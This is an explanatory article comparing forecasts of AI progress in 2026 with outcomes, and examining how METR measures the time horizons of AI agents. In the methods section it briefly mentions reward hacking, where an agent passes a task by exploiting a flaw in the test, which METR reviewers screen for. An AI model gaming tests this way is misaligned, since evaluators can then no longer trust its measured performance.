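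Greenblatt's change of mind is a different kind of evidence, because the report itself persuaded him. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times faster. He wrote that if he came to believe it, he would tentatively move his median for an Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years. He estimated that this uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, close to the 1.7 times that the AI Futures Project later inferred from METR's report. Greenblatt had said in advance what would change his mind, so his revision looks less like a reaction to the mood in November. But he still had to trust METR's reading of evidence that the public cannot check.

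### The points in dispute

The two sides disagree about seven questions:

1. Has progress outrun the forecasts? Compared with *AI 2027*, METR's estimate of the speed-up is a few months ahead of schedule, while Naam's task lengths are far behind.
2. Does a time horizon measure an agent's general ability, or mostly its skill at tasks that are easy to grade?
3. How much shorter are time horizons in real research work, and is the gap growing?
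4. How much does AI speed up developers and researchers, and how far can their own estimates be trusted?
5. Has the overall rate of progress doubled or risen by less, and has it risen outside Anthropic?
6. Did AI cause the rise, or did human discoveries, catching up and higher spending do most of it?
7. Will a speed-up lead to further speed-ups, or will human judgment and compute hold it back?

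## What forecasters predicted and what happened

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons is probably the best-documented surprise of 2026, because she gave a median and a range in January and explained by early March why they already looked too low. In mid-January the best model on METR's tasks was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up more recently, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40.

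A faster trend, doubling every four months, would also have led from five hours to 40 in a year. Cotra's forecast implied about a one-in-five chance of even faster growth.

In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured at all.

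The measurement alone supports a smaller revision. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, 12 hours in February would grow to about 32 by December, which is above her median but inside her range. Reaching 100 hours by then would take about three doublings in ten months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the old trend would lead to about 14 by December, and the January forecast would have been too high.

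Cotra knew the estimate was noisy, and she had other reasons for the change. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents had also managed a few very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. It may never be possible to score the forecast exactly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

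In an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored ten other forecasts with help from two AI models. In each of five areas, she had named one task she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing in 2026 and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. At those odds, AI would be expected to complete about five of the ten by the end of December. By mid-August, it had finished two Pokémon games and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a passable visual novel, and it had proved results that might merit publication in a top mathematics journal, though perhaps it couldn't write the paper. That is roughly four of the ten tasks in seven and a half months. No agent was close to organizing a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

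She had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some she considers more bullish, told her this seemed a bit high. Nothing public suggests it has happened, but that is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast.

### METR's staff and the expert panel

METR's staff expected much the same as Cotra. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, they gave an average chance of 68% that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Twelve people answered the first question and ten the second. Their answers imply a median a little above 20 hours, or nearly three doublings in about a year. They also saw roughly a 40% chance that METR would have too few long tasks to report a comparable number at all, a concern that has since proved reasonable.

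The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a much larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", who have very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel matters here because FRI records everyone's answers before anyone knows the outcome.

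Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, a level the panel had expected to take most of the year to reach. The median expert's forecast implied one doubling every seven months, which matched the old trend almost exactly.

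The panel's longer-range forecasts for the same benchmark also look slow. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos's result, so even at the old rate a model would reach it in early 2027.

Forecasts from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, in November and December 2025, were also too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so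 GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the difference in underlying ability was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Both of these misses concern software tasks that a computer can grade. The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defines roughly as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost. That forecast is for a much later date and can't be scored yet. The median expert gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. FRI asked when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. FRI had to revise its account of an earlier LEAP question after critics found an error related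 to this kind of wording.

### Forecasts from 2022 and the start of 2025

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

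A more bullish group did better. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mostly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that the group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasts were too low on cybersecurity and computer use, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems.

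They also heavily underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

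Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Similarly, FRI found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Success at forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore a poor guide to whose timeline to trust.

### Forecasts of acceleration

In 2025, METR and FRI asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. METR (2025) measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. For example, using twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much for the same result counts as a fourfold increase. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it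 had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow at least a millionfold in two.

The experts gave a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, respectively. METR's November estimate does not settle the question because it is a doubling at one company, while the question requires a tripling measured against an earlier baseline. There were also only 18 participants, so a few different answers could shift the medians substantially.

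Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, does not seem to have moved far by August. The AI Futures Project then cited a private estimate of his that AI had made research labor 1.7 times as productive. His rule of thumb for research speed turns this into

1.7^0.55 ≈ 1.3.

Overall progress would speed up by less than that, because some of it comes from larger training runs. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, so it is a little less likely that they found a doubling because they were looking for one.

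The AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up later inferred from METR's report. His settings produced the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' distributions. thezvi says Kokotajlo gave the speed-up about a 4% chance, but that figure was the output of a model with his parameters, and he did not state it as a forecast at the time. Events with a 4% probability should still happen about one time in 25, but if METR is right, the model was probably missing something.

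### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the obvious place to look for forecasts that were too fast. The group included many numbers in the scenario so that they could check it later. The scenario was at the fast end of what they expected. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance of a "superhuman coder" by 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

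The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue, however, was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

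Whether task length grew faster than predicted depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from an April 2025 model. But the graph originally shared for that model contained an error that made the predicted growth look faster, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown there.

The scenario's trajectory is harder to keep up with in 2026 because it gets steeper. Even the corrected version reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. Mythos's 80% horizon in May was three hours, about a fortieth of that. Later models will have closed some of the gap, but reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings from Mythos's level in under eight months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that agents' real work at OpenAI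 is even further behind the scenario.

By August 2026, the group estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project (2026)). China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario described. The group also judged AI's contribution to research to be well behind schedule. In a reply to a reader, the group said its starting estimate had been too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

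Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be ahead on this measure and still far behind on task length, because help with many short tasks can add up. In the scenario, AI that helped this much could also complete much longer tasks.

The comparison also involves two different speeds. In the scenario, AI makes research on software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues take from METR's report applies to all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, which AI does not directly speed up. Suppose software normally accounts for half of progress. To make the total 1.7 times as fast, software research then has to go 2.4 times as fast:

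0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7.

The half is only an illustration, but the required speed stays above 1.9 as long as software's share is less than about 78%.

The verdict changed between August and November mostly because of new evidence. In August the forecasters relied on their own estimates of uplift, and in November on METR's report. If AI is making overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives a figure of 1.6 times for software research, and events would again be behind the scenario.

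The forecasters had in the meantime moved away from the part of the scenario that now looks most accurate. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did. A significant reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before then. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had contributed estimates to the project, says that the forecasters drifted toward its more conservative view during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. The less-than-4% figure came from a later version of the more cautious December model. On this one question, the original scenario was closer to METR's estimate.

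### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies have also made forecasts, usually as goals. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes his warning that "we may totally fail at this goal". On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal, and published data on its progress.

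The description of the goal had changed a little by then. In October, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented the intern as a system that would use massive computation to speed up researchers' work significantly, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*. The following September, OpenAI defined it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). A system could meet the September definition without speeding up researchers' work significantly, for instance if checking its work took them as long as doing it themselves.

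Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's definition allows any amount of human direction. The increase in experiments also coincided with a larger supply of compute.

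KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* (2026) objects that these figures mostly measure activity rather than how many discoveries held up or how many improvements went into a model. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it is "still learning how to measure" research with agents.

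The claim is believable under OpenAI's definition, which fits what other companies report about their agents, but it is a weak test of anyone's ability to forecast. It would have been a strong test if OpenAI had published a set of research tasks in October 2025, with a required success rate and a limit on human help, and let an outside evaluator run it.

Anthropic's best-known forecast is also hard to judge. According to Redwood Research, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The deadline has not quite passed, and people could easily disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

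### The forecasts side by side

In the table, "too slow" means that AI moved faster than the forecast.

| Date | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FRI tournament: experts; superforecasters | AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6%; 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
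| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median | Annualized revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
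| April 2025 | *AI 2027* model, central path | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 working weeks | About 3 hours in May | Too fast so far |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Speed-up of software research, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | Five months ahead, if METR is right | Too slow, if METR is right |
| 2025 | METR and FRI pilot: experts; superforecasters | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20%; 8% | Not yet known | Open |
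| October 2025 | OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026 | "Plausible" | OpenAI says it succeeded | About right, on its own definition |
| Late 2025 | METR staff | 50% time horizon above 16 hours, end of 2026 | 68% | Too long to measure reliably | Hard to score |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts, median | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Too slow, in her view |
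| Before November 2026 | Greenblatt | Speed-up in 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times | METR: about 2 (1.3–3) | Probably too slow |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts, median | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Too slow |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project model, Kokotajlo's settings | AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November | Under 4% | 1.7 times, inferred from METR | Too slow, if METR is right |

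Most of the verdicts are "too slow", but the table exaggerates how consistently AI has beaten expectations, because forecasters who were surprised have more reason to write about their surprise and journalists have more reason to quote them. If a hundred forecasts are scattered evenly around the true value, about fifty will be too low, and those forecasters can all truthfully say that progress was faster than they expected. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's report, notes that six weeks before it, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

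For this reason, the results for whole groups are better evidence, and they are more mixed. The FRI experts underestimated the pace of progress in every case with a known outcome. The AI Digest respondents, who were unusually bullish, were about right on benchmarks in 2025. So through 2025, AI improved faster than most experts expected, but not much faster than enthusiasts expected. The evidence that it has since exceeded the enthusiasts' expectations too comes mainly from METR's report and from time horizons that METR can barely measure.

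The choice of questions introduces another bias. Forecasters prefer questions with clear answers, and Cotra notes that easily specified tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Unusually, her own list included a child's birthday party and a wedding, where agents had made less progress.

One remedy is to publish and grade every forecast, as the annual State of AI Report does. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The forecasters grade themselves, though, and the number of misses does not show whether they expected too much or too little.

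### Extending the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula either. FRI cautions that the formula did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Few of the questions were about AI.

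Extending the trend is also difficult when the trend may have changed. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report gave a doubling time of seven months but noted that it might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. Only six data points supported the faster rate. A forecaster who relied on the longer record would have made roughly the LEAP panel's forecast and underestimated the pace of progress. Using the six points would have given a better forecast for early 2026, but no one could have known that in advance. The post itself predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

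Two people can even apply the same method to the same model and get very different answers. Before METR tested Mythos, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line through the capability scores and time horizons of earlier models and estimated its 50% horizon at about 16 hours. Another analyst converted the jump in Mythos's ECI score into 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours:

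12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

METR's tasks cannot reliably distinguish 16 hours from 87, so its benchmark cannot settle which of them was closer.

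## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

METR's benchmark easily distinguishes a model that can finish one-hour tasks from one that can finish four-hour tasks, but it doesn't measure the best models of 2026 well. The method estimates where each model's limit falls between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so it needs plenty of both. The best models now fail too few of the benchmark's tasks.

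### From tasks to a time horizon

A single benchmark usually covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and questions hard enough for the models of 2025. To get around this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined three collections into one set of 170 tasks and used the time humans take to complete each task as the common scale.

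Of these tasks, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program scores every answer.

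METR then pays people to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents get. Most of these "baseliners" attended a top-100 university, and they average about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people finish in two and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. METR excludes failed attempts, and on the two collections of longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no reliable human time, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

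The agents then try the same tasks. METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacking", where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR then counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, it sets the pass mark at a human level. On the eight-hour research problems, for instance, the agent has to match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

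METR fits a curve to these results with the formula

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's results. Similar tasks count for less, so nine variations on one task together have three times the weight of a single unrelated task.

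When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. With natural logarithms it can also take the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The odds of success depend only on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon, so going from 10 minutes to 20 reduces them by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20. This is an assumption about how difficulty grows with length, and METR's data only partly support it.

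Each task has to be a coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

Agents therefore need to notice and recover from their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a 2024 model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. o1's most common fault was giving up too early, which accounted for 16 of its failures, although the tasks it failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

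### The 80% horizon and the shape of the curve

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length of task at which METR expects four successes in five. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

*t*₈₀ = *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap was wider. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but two months after its release the longest 80% horizon of any model was only 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was therefore at most an eighth of its 50% horizon, and its slope was at most

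*β* = ln 4 / ln 8 = 2/3.

This curve is shallow, so the agent fails at a fair number of tasks far shorter than its horizon and should succeed at some that are far longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Each additional stretch of work then multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction, like radioactive decay:

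*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

This formula reaches 80% when *t* is 0.32 times *h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. For Opus 4.6 that would be 3.9 hours, more than twice the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by then. The table shows how much the two models differ, assuming a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 2/3.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
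|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 31% | 10% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 15% | Under 0.01% |

Real curves are probably shallower because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If only length mattered and each run were independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time.

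An agent's chance of success can therefore differ widely between tasks at its 50% time horizon. It may be very reliable at some of them, while running it again often won't help with one it has failed. Users still have to find out which tasks it does reliably, and checking a long piece of work can take a lot of time.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose main problem is reliability, and that METR's tasks are still long enough to measure models at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, because the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was only a few hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length than of 16 hours.

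METR says the choice of threshold makes little difference to the trend. In its 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result. The curve implies a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds for Opus 4.6, but this number cannot replace a measurement because it comes almost entirely from the curve's assumed shape.

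### Time horizons from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In the table, the estimates up to Opus 4.5 come from a revision METR published in January 2026, and the other two come from later updates. The last column shows the upper bound of each 95% confidence interval divided by the lower bound.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
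| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6 |

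METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The estimate depends on which tasks and years the fit includes.

| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Old set, 170 tasks | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Old set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
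| New set, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Old set | Since 2024 | 109 days | Not given |
| New set | Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given |

In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the estimates for the same models changed. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it says can easily happen without a strict rule for choosing tasks.

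The starting year matters even more. Over a year, a horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Someone who thinks progress sped up in 2024 will prefer the 89-day figure, but it is based on few models. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly 105 days, and warns that this too could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose.

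Horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially since 2019, and probably faster since 2023 or 2024 than before, though how much faster is uncertain by about a factor of two. These figures don't establish the broader claim that AI is speeding up.

### Why measurement fails at the top

Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of tasks that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the longest took only about 30 hours.

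To measure a model's horizon precisely, METR needs hard tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, making it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved four reliably and failed every time at only five. Its estimated horizon therefore depends heavily on those five tasks and on the shape of the curve.

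The lengths of these tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January revision, and used estimates for the other 26. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true lengths, the best models' measured horizons could be nearly double what they should be, while those of weaker models, which depend on shorter tasks, would barely change. This would make the trend look steeper than it is.

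Timing people on longer tasks quickly becomes expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt a task. For 30 tasks that each take a working month of 167 hours, this would require

30 × 4 × 167 ≈ 20,000 hours,

or about ten working years, which is eight times as much human work as went into the original paper. Some of it would also be wasted, because people don't always succeed.

When the data are this thin, small statistical choices can visibly change the estimate. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The correction was much smaller than the error bars but larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's entire horizon a year earlier. David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee, had warned on Twitter: "When we say the measurement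 is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

However, the intervals make comparing two models look harder than it is. The low end of Opus 4.6's interval equals METR's best estimate for Opus 4.5, but most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for all models. If METR's eight-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, both models' horizons will come out too long, and the ratio between them will hardly change. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

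This defense weakens once two models can do almost every task in the set. In April 2026, a forum post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR would be able to show that Mythos was better than Opus 4.5, but not that it was better than Opus 4.6. The following month, METR published an estimate for Mythos that was only a minimum, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day. In a reply to the post, someone involved in METR's work agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem" and said METR was working on it.

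The post also objected that METR might underestimate models because it did not test them inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. A later update to the post said that METR had tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and did not find a significant difference. This answers the objection for Opus 4.5 but not for later models.

### Objections to the tasks and the timings

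Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

METR accepts much of this. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily job. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Success on companies' real tasks is measured separately, and the figures from OpenAI and Google are far lower.

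The disagreement is mainly about the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend is not limited to very tidy problems. But a program scores even the messiest of these tasks, so the test cannot measure how quickly agents are improving at work that no program can grade.

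Witkin also objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. The choice of people makes a large difference. When METR tried the method on changes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take someone who knows the code between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR therefore compares the people it times to new hires and says its times are probably too long for experts.

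An error of this kind changes the doubling time only if it varies with the length of the task. If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is half as long too, and horizons still double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found an example of an error that does vary in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human times. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. The estimates seem to have been too low for the easiest problems, which made the older, weaker models look worse and the growth look faster. Since most of METR's long tasks also rely on estimates, a similar error could affect its latest results.

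Even if human times were measured perfectly, they would be an imperfect measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalyzed all 228 tasks using a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Longer tasks were clearly harder for AI overall, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

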